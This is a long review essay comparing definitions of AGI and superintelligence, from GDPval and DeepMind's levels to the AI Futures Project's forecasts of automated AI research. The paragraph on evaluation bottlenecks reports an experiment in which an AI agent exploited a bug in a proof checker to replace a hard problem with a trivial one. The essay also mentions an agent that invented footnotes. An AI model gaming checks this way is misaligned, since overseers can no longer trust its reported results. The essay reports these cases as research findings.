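OpenAI's researchers have tried to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The researchers took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP and, within each, chose the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer.

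Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. GDPval prices each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation, so a seven-hour task in a job that pays $50 an hour is worth $350. This is the second solution to the price problem, because a task keeps its value in GDPval even when AI can do it for a few cents.

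The researchers scored the models by showing other experts in the same occupation unlabeled work from a human and an AI and asking which was better. They did this for 220 of the tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that was as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate but lost points for formatting. The scores of OpenAI's models had risen roughly linearly over time.

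These scores are less precise than they look, because two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. The measure also counts ties in the AI's favour. A model that won 35 percent of comparisons, tied 15 percent and lost 50 percent would score 50 percent, even though the experts preferred the human's work more often. "Outperform" in the charter would seem to require more wins than losses. But GDPval compares models with experienced professionals, who are harder to beat than the typical worker.

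GDPval's main limitation is that it tests tasks rather than jobs. It leaves out physical work, even within its 44 occupations, and tasks that depend on talking to other people, specialised company software or unwritten knowledge. The model receives all the necessary information at the start and makes one attempt. In most jobs, working out what needs doing is part of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. A perfect score would therefore show that AI was good at most of the well-defined computer tasks in these occupations, which is close to the first reading in the table above.

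This limitation mattered within months of GDPval's release, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts but the effects of AI on the economy were still muted. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) offers two explanations. The first is that a benchmark has to be quick to run and easy to score, so its tasks are cleaner than real ones. To illustrate the difference, the writer gave AI agents three tasks from work at Epoch, which researches AI progress. One agent rebuilt a website for a complicated economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. Another drafted an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that the human writer would rather have started again. The third task was the tedious one of copying a finished article to a publishing platform, and the agent that got furthest invented the footnotes.

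The strongest models have improved a lot since that test in February 2026 and might now do all three tasks well. The second explanation doesn't depend on how good the models were. When AI takes over one part of a job, the worker spends more time on the other parts, and one of those becomes the new bottleneck. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for instance, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The writer gave AI an even chance of managing each of the three tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029, but expected to stay employed for some years after that. This shift between tasks resembles what happened to the work of 1800, but within one person's job instead of across the whole economy.

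Economic effects can also lag behind capability because adoption is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, and they see GDPval as a way to learn what AI can do before it is widely adopted. It seems useful for this, provided that people don't take parity on tasks to mean parity on jobs. It is harder to say how close the latest models are to the charter's definition, even on this limited measure, because OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

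### Whether to keep the definition

The main strength of the charter's definition is that people outside an AI company can check at least some of it. They can compare an AI's work with a professional's, or see whether a firm still needs a person in the role. They don't have to decide whether the AI is conscious or understands what it is doing. The early definition by Pennachin and Goertzel includes a program's "own thoughts, worries, feelings", which nobody knows how to test. The economy also contains far more kinds of work than any benchmark, so it would be hard for a company to train a model to look good on all of them without making it generally capable.

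Whether AI can do most paid work, as the definition requires, also matters for wages, taxes and the balance of power between countries. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explains the effect on the balance of power well. Many capable AI agents would be like a skilled workforce that never rests, so a country could in effect turn money into labour by buying chips. Its economic strength might then depend less on its population and more on how many AI chips it has.

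Toner's proposal to drop the word "AGI" applies to the charter's definition as much as to any other. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but well below human level in most ways. People mainly use the word to say that AI still has a long way to go, for which "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" works just as well, or to predict a fundamental change in the world, for which she proposes more specific milestones.

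This second point is a serious problem for the charter's definition. It's hard to think of anything that would change when AI went from doing 49 percent of economically valuable work to 51 percent. Much more might change when AI could do all of the work in some important area, because until then the remaining human workers limit how fast the work can go. Fully automated AI research, for instance, could lead to rapid further improvements. But such milestones have some of the same ambiguities as the charter. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what cost, and people could argue for years about whether AI research was "fully" automated if a few researchers still chose the goals. Toner's milestones are better because each comes with a reason to care about it, which helps settle how strictly to interpret it.

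OpenAI seems to be relying less on the word "AGI". Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles he published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the 2018 charter did.

The share of economically valuable work that AI is able to do can be a poor warning sign of danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives expert-level virology and autonomous AI research as examples of dangerous abilities, and both fields employ few people. An AI could match the best virologists, and perhaps enable a small group to build a biological weapon, while hardly increasing that share. It could pass both thresholds years before it could do most paid work, and a government that waited for AI to meet the charter's definition would have missed them.

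But a list of dangerous capabilities has gaps too. Mass unemployment wouldn't come from any single capability, so it would never appear on such a list. The list also depends on somebody thinking of each danger in advance, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that AI might lead to weapons that nobody can foresee today. A broad measure of what AI can do, even a crude one, is therefore a useful addition.

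The charter's definition therefore seems worth keeping for questions about jobs and wages, but much less so for security or the speed of AI research. Even for jobs, a forecaster has to fill in what OpenAI left open. For example, they could forecast when AI will be able to do complete jobs that together accounted for more than half of all US wages for computer-based work in 2025. The AI would have to need no more supervision than a typical employee and cost no more than the employee's 2025 wage. This version is clumsy and borderline cases still need judgement, but two people who gave different dates for it would mostly be disagreeing about AI rather than about the definition. The milestone falls between baby AGI and mature AGI. If AI learned to do the best-paid jobs first, it could be reached while most office workers were still better than AI at their own jobs.

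## Google DeepMind's scale from minimal AGI to superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with people's cognitive abilities, whereas OpenAI's definition is based on paid work. The researchers have published several schemes for making this comparison since 2023. The schemes use much the same labels but differ in which people AI is compared with, so the same label marks different levels of capability.

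### The 2023 levels

The earliest scheme is the Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023. It rates AI systems on performance (how well they do tasks compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). Narrow systems handle one clearly defined set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The scale has five levels of performance above "No AI". An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of adults who can write English. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, calls the 99th-percentile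 level "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, explains that a general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and an AI beats 99 percent of skilled adults at 45 of them, matches the median skilled adult at 10, and is no better than an unskilled person at the other 45. It is a Competent AGI because it reaches the median on 55 tasks. If it fell below the median on six of those 10, it would drop to Emerging AGI, even though it would still beat 99 percent of skilled adults at 45 tasks. The rating of a system with uneven abilities can therefore depend on the tasks at which it is mediocre.

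According to a copy of their table on the blog Zbigatron, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Emerging AGI in 2023 and marked Competent AGI "not yet achieved". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that these models were already Competent or Expert at some narrow tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems from about 2024 were still Emerging on the same scale.

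AI's best performances have improved enormously since then. The 2023 table listed short essays and simple coding as tasks that language models did competently. By late 2026, Genewein and colleagues had collected examples that included a proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Whether the strongest models have reached Competent AGI is less clear, because Morris and colleagues saw the need for a benchmark of suitable tasks but didn't supply one. The "Competent" rating seems defensible if most of the tasks are short and well specified, but doubtful if many involve running a project for months.

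Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the framework for treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality, the top two being mastery of most human cognitive domains and mastery of all of them. This distinction would help with forecasts, because it accounts for much of the difference between baby AGI and mature AGI.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, running from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a hospital could use an Expert-level system only as a consultant. By contrast, OpenAI's charter and the working definition of mature AGI both require autonomy.

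### Shane Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, uses fewer levels. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including the rare feats of the greatest scientists and composers, and ASI goes well beyond that. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and predicted full AGI within a decade, or by about the end of 2035.

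The 2028 date is a median, but "within a decade" has no stated probability, so it could be another median or a much more confident prediction. Either way, a seven-year gap between minimal and full AGI would be consistent with what Legg said.

This gap explains some apparent disagreement within DeepMind. In January 2026, Hassabis's "five to ten years" meant 2031 to 2036, while Legg's 2028 date was for minimal AGI. Hassabis's Davos definition is close to Legg's full AGI, with the added requirement of an athlete's body, and their dates for that level fit together well. Hassabis later estimated 2028 or 2029, which fits minimal AGI better and slightly strengthens the suspicion that his definition had become less demanding.

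According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg said in September 2026 that he was still "comfortable" with his forecast for minimal AGI and that executives at NVIDIA and OpenAI had declared AGI prematurely. His position makes sense if minimal AGI must do nearly everything an ordinary person can, because a system that excels at mathematics but can't learn on the job would then fall short. The same article reports that DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which could mean minimal or full AGI depending on whose brain is meant.

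### A profile of ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is DeepMind's attempt to replace such judgements with measurements. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

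The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Evaluators first give the AI many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the sample of adults with a secondary education. Finally, they compare the results to give the AI a percentile for each of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues don't combine these percentiles into one score.

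Strength in one faculty may not make up for weakness in another. An AI at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 5th in learning averages about the 90th percentile, the same as an AI at the 90th in all ten. But the first might never master a new employer's procedures, while the second probably would. Burnell and colleagues expect that a serious weakness in even one faculty would leave an AI unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. Chojecki's geometric mean reduces this problem by penalising weaknesses, but it still produces a single number, which can't show where the weakness is.

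Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as one that can match at least half of the sample. That description understates the standard, because most people would fall short in at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten (½ to the tenth power is 1/1,024). The actual share would be larger, because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. An AI that met this standard would have more even abilities than a typical person.

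A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample. That still wouldn't establish full AGI in Legg's sense, because even a large sample is unlikely to include someone like Einstein. Burnell and colleagues say such a result would need further scrutiny. No one can fill in a complete profile yet, because they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public.

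The same AI can score very differently on a cognitive profile and an economic test. An AI slightly above the median in all ten faculties might still be a poor accountant, since most adults with a secondary education can't do accounts either. Another AI might produce excellent accounts on a test like GDPval but be unable to remember the accounts it produced last month. A cognitive profile doesn't change when the price of AI's work collapses, so it avoids the price problem that complicates OpenAI's definition, but it can't show whether anyone would pay for the work. Burnell and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, using cognitive tests to explain why a system fails and tests of real workflows to predict its economic effects. The DeepMind Institute, which Legg launched in September 2026, has taken up economic thresholds in a separate essay.

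### From AGI to ASI

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November, starts at AGI, where most of this work stops. It defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with both minimal AGI and the Competent AGI of 2023. But the 2023 standard is much harder on specialised work, because it compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI would have to draft a contract as well as the median person with that skill, whereas the median person overall can't draft one at all.

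Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on a continuum of intelligence based on the Legg-Hutter score. This score measures an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. It is the sum over all such tasks of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the agent's expected reward on the task and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit description.

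The upper end of the continuum is Universal AI, which researchers define mathematically through an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, assigns higher initial probabilities to simpler ones, and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. By definition, no agent can get a higher Legg-Hutter score, but no computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approximate it.

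The continuum supports the claim that human intelligence is just one point on a long scale. It doesn't help with dating milestones, because nobody can calculate a person's or a chatbot's score, and Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally.

Google DeepMind's definition of ASI is more concrete. On virtually every kind of task, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. In medicine, this would mean doing in a year what an entire research field could achieve against one disease in a decade. Taken literally, the speed requirement is too strict for some tasks, because patients in a clinical trial don't recover ten times faster when a more capable system runs the trial. The requirement makes more sense if it applies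 only to the thinking.

Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which AI would be superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it made no difference to its performance. They rejected this partly because it could be much harder to meet. People might keep using AI to improve their own abilities, and so remain useful to it long after it could outperform any group working without AI.

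### Four pathways and seven bottlenecks

The most familiar pathway from AGI to ASI is to keep scaling up models, data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, driven by three trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. If spending stayed flat while the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years instead of three.

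Another pathway is a change of paradigm, such as a new architecture or training method. A third is for many AGIs to work together, as people do in companies and research fields. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This could happen through better code and chip designs, AI output that becomes training data for the next model, or a division of labour that frees up resources for further specialisation.

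The pathways can all operate at once, but only scaling has a track record that forecasters can fit a model to. A forecast that relies on any other pathway depends much more on judgement.

Genewein and colleagues listed six bottlenecks in June and seven in the revision, and they regard the importance of each as an open question. Developers might run out of good training data, although AI can generate some of its own through simulation and practice. The money, chips and energy for further scaling might run short. Neural networks in their present form might also be inadequate, and they still mention limitations in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning in the revised paper.

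Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more human researchers takes years and costs a lot. But with effective compute growing tenfold a year, an AI company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. Genewein and colleagues therefore suspect this bottleneck is minor. That seems right for the thinking, but less so for the experiments, because 18 times as many researchers would all want to run them.

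The "abstraction barrier" is a more fundamental objection. AI learns mostly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the case for a low ceiling on what AI can discover, but they don't settle whether it can form new concepts, because a proof can be very original and still use only existing ones. Even if the barrier held for each AI, a large group of them might outperform human organisations.

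Evaluation is a problem because nobody knows how to measure general intelligence once it exceeds that of humans. AI under pressure to score well also tends to find flaws in the test that it can exploit. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some of the other agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A company that used scores from exploitable tests to guide self-improvement could make its AI better at cheating while believing that the AI was getting smarter.

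The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries and companies makes one less likely. The paper also assumes that researchers solve alignment well enough, which leaves out another possible source of delay. It calls this a significant working assumption, so its pathways describe what is technically possible more than what is likely to happen.

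### Stalling early or passing through

Genewein and colleagues think it would be strange for progress to stop exactly at human level, because several bottlenecks would have to become impassable at about the same point. Even then, developers could run more copies of the AGI they had. They believe progress is more likely either to stall before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to "weak" ASI. They have low confidence in this view. It also assumes no intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement would make the transition much faster.

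The argument against AI progress stopping exactly at human level is fairly convincing. It gives less reason to rule out slow progress just above that level, because large groups of AGIs might lose much of their advantage to poor coordination, or all fail at the same problem. The main implication for forecasters is that their dates for AGI and weak ASI should move together. Someone who accepts the argument and doubts ASI should mostly doubt AGI too.

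The paper gives no median date for ASI. It concludes that progress past AGI and into ASI "within the next decade or two" can't easily be dismissed. That wording is compatible with a probability of 10% or 60%.

In *What comes after AGI?*, a solo essay for the DeepMind Institute on 19 November 2026, Genewein (2026) wrote that the period beyond AGI was moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance. The essay keeps the four pathways but puts more emphasis on how they reinforce one another. According to HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘*, a Japanese summary, he expects economic and geopolitical competition to shift effort to the other pathways if one of them stalls. This makes a long plateau less likely than it seems when each bottleneck is considered separately.

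In the essay, Genewein also thinks the number of agents of today's quality that the world can run could well grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within ten years, even after allowing for practical limits on infrastructure and algorithms. A billionfold increase in ten years is about eightfold a year, slightly slower than the paper's extrapolation. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on the essay, he also thinks greater speed and numbers might be enough to turn AGI into some forms of superintelligence, though they wouldn't guarantee every ability it needs.

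The essay also sets a higher bar for AGI than the paper does. HeadTopics describes a fairly smooth passage from today's AI to *expert-level* AGI and then to superhuman AI, whereas AGI in the paper is at the level of the median person. The gap between AGI and ASI in his forecast therefore starts from a higher level of capability and should be shorter.

### DeepMind's levels on the four-stage scheme

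| DeepMind's level | Human comparison | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (2023) | An unskilled person | Below baby AGI, or its earliest form |
| Competent AGI (2023) | The median skilled adult, on most tasks | Between baby AGI and mature AGI |
| Minimal AGI (Legg); AGI in *From AGI to ASI* | A typical person | Between baby AGI and mature AGI |
| Expert and Virtuoso AGI (2023) | The top 10 percent and top 1 percent of skilled adults, on most tasks | Mature AGI, if it is reliable and has few gaps |
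| Full AGI (Legg) | The best that human minds have done | Between mature AGI and baby ASI |
| Superhuman AGI (2023) | Every individual person | Baby ASI |
| ASI in *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Between baby ASI and mature ASI |
| Universal AI | None; it is a theoretical limit | Beyond mature ASI |

Full AGI is the hardest stage to place. No human has matched both the greatest physicists and the greatest composers, so an AI that did would be beyond any individual, even if it never beat the best person in any one field. Statements from DeepMind also differ on what full AGI requires. At Davos, Hassabis treated coming up with a theory like general relativity as part of AGI. Genewein and colleagues quote him describing nearly the same feat and present it as a possible "true test" of ASI. An AI that could do this might count as AGI in one forecast and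 as superintelligence in another.

The ASI of *From AGI to ASI* is clearly stronger than baby ASI, which only has to beat the best individual experts. But it falls well short of mature ASI and Bostrom's strong superintelligence, because a research field of 40,000 people is a tiny part of humanity. Humanity is about 200,000 times larger than that field, so if only the number of copies mattered, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would close the gap in a little over five years. Poor coordination could make it take much longer, and recursive self-improvement could make it much quicker. A forecaster who expects DeepMind's ASI in 2035 might therefore agree with one who expects Bostrom's strong superintelligence in 2040.

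## The AI Futures Project's milestones for automated AI research

How quickly AI moves from one stage to the next depends heavily on how much AI research it can do itself. When AI automates AI research, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the research on its successor. Automating most other work, such as reading medical scans, doesn't have this effect. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, therefore builds its milestones around AI's ability to build AI. Ajeya Cotra has her own measure of research automation, while Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI instead.

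### The milestones

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI passes four milestones:

- The superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.
- The superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the cognitive work of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.
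- The superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- ASI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by about the end of that year. A supplement on takeoff gives the four milestones progress multipliers of about 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it.

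The group's later forecasts come from a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which starts from a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches this milestone when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The superhuman AI researcher now has a similar definition, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

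These definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. Suppose a company's engineers could finish 100 projects a year without AI, AI could finish 110 without the engineers, and the two together could finish 300. The AI is an Automated Coder, because the company would rather keep it than the engineers. But the company would lose almost two-thirds of its output if it fired the engineers, so they would probably keep their jobs for a while.

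The more general milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) are Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and ASI. The project defines TED-AI as AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and its members mean TED-AI when they give dates for AGI. The *AI Futures Model* defines ASI as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

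### What a progress multiplier does

If the step from one milestone to the next would take human researchers five years, a multiplier of 20 shortens it to three months. If the multiplier rises to 40 halfway through the work, the first half takes a month and a half, the second half takes about three weeks, and the whole step takes a little over two months. Automated research can therefore make each gap shorter than the last, provided that the multiplier rises faster than the remaining problems get harder.

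Two forecasters who agree about how much AI speeds up research can still expect very different takeoffs, because they may disagree about how much research is left. At a multiplier of 20, for example, a forecaster who thought the same step would take people 50 years would expect it to take 30 months.

The effect of the multiplier also depends on whether it applies to all AI progress or only to algorithms. AI has improved through both better algorithms and more computing power, and faster thinking by researchers doesn't speed up the construction of chip factories. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *ai 2027*, algorithms account for about half of the progress since 2020 in the scenario, so algorithmic progress at ten times the usual rate gives about five times the overall progress even if computing power stays constant. By the same reasoning, a multiplier of 20 on algorithms alone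 would be about 10 overall, and the five-year step would take six months instead of three.

Making employees more productive doesn't speed up a company's AI progress by the same factor. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still spends much of their time on other work or waiting for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' labour about fivefold to double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling progress would require a speedup of around fortyfold. Reports that AI has made staff "four times as productive" can therefore support different forecasts.

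### Extrapolating to the first milestone

The AI Futures Model originally forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses time horizons to compare models of very different ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* explains that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

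Requiring more reliability can greatly shorten the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In 2023, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI by task length. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-hour AGI would beat most experts at most things they can do in an hour, but might fail at a project that takes them a month. Ngo's measure is much broader than METR's, which relies mainly on software tasks, so a model with a one-hour time horizon on METR's tests isn't necessarily a one-hour AGI.

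Extrapolating a time horizon requires an assumption about whether the doubling time stays constant. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year, after seven doublings, or 28 months. It reaches eight working years after ten doublings, or 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches the same two lengths after about 21 and 26 months and becomes infinite by month 40.

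The forecast date for the Automated Coder therefore depends on whether horizon doublings speed up and on what horizon it needs, and the evidence doesn't settle either question. The AI Futures Project accepts that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the project's model because changing the one parameter that controls how the difficulty of each doubling grows could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's.

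In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The other, the group's favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means AI isn't helping.

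To apply the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If AI were speeding up engineers by only 4 percent in August, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the same growth rate would give spring 2030. With a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

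The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own. Still, coding uplift seems a better basis for forecasts than time horizons, because it is more closely related to the milestone.

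After the Automated Coder milestone, the model relies on a feedback loop. AI that does the coding lets a company try more ideas, which leads to better algorithms and then to more capable AI. That AI is better at coding and at "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Good enough taste turns an automated coder into an automated researcher, and the loop speeds up again. In August the group began simulating the training runs that companies need to turn better algorithms into more capable AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

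### How the forecasts moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before then.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) reported that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027, and 21 months of predicted progress takes about 32 months at 65 percent of the pace. They expected some further delay because growth in computing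 power and staff would slow.

The 65 percent figure averages very different measures. Second Thoughts objected that AI's uplift to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted by then, and that the average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Someone replying on the forecasters' behalf noted that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The objection is strong for this scenario in particular, because its takeoff depends far more on research uplift than on revenue.

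The forecasts then moved earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace and moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median for it was about 2030.

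The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Their main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier.

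METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

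A multiplier of 1.7 is small beside the scenario's later figures, since it only cuts a year of research to about seven months. What matters for the forecast is how early it came. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it puts AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
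|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The first estimate moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because that speedup implies slower growth than in most of the simulations.

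All of this depends heavily on how fast one company's models have improved. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own reservations. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI's share is 80 percent throughout that range, its own contribution could be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6.

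OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17 percent higher, but the two periods overlap, which could hide some of the acceleration.

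In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. His more cautious number seems reasonable. The METR report is important evidence, but the median moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, mostly because of one heavily redacted report, which suggests the next report could move it a long way too.

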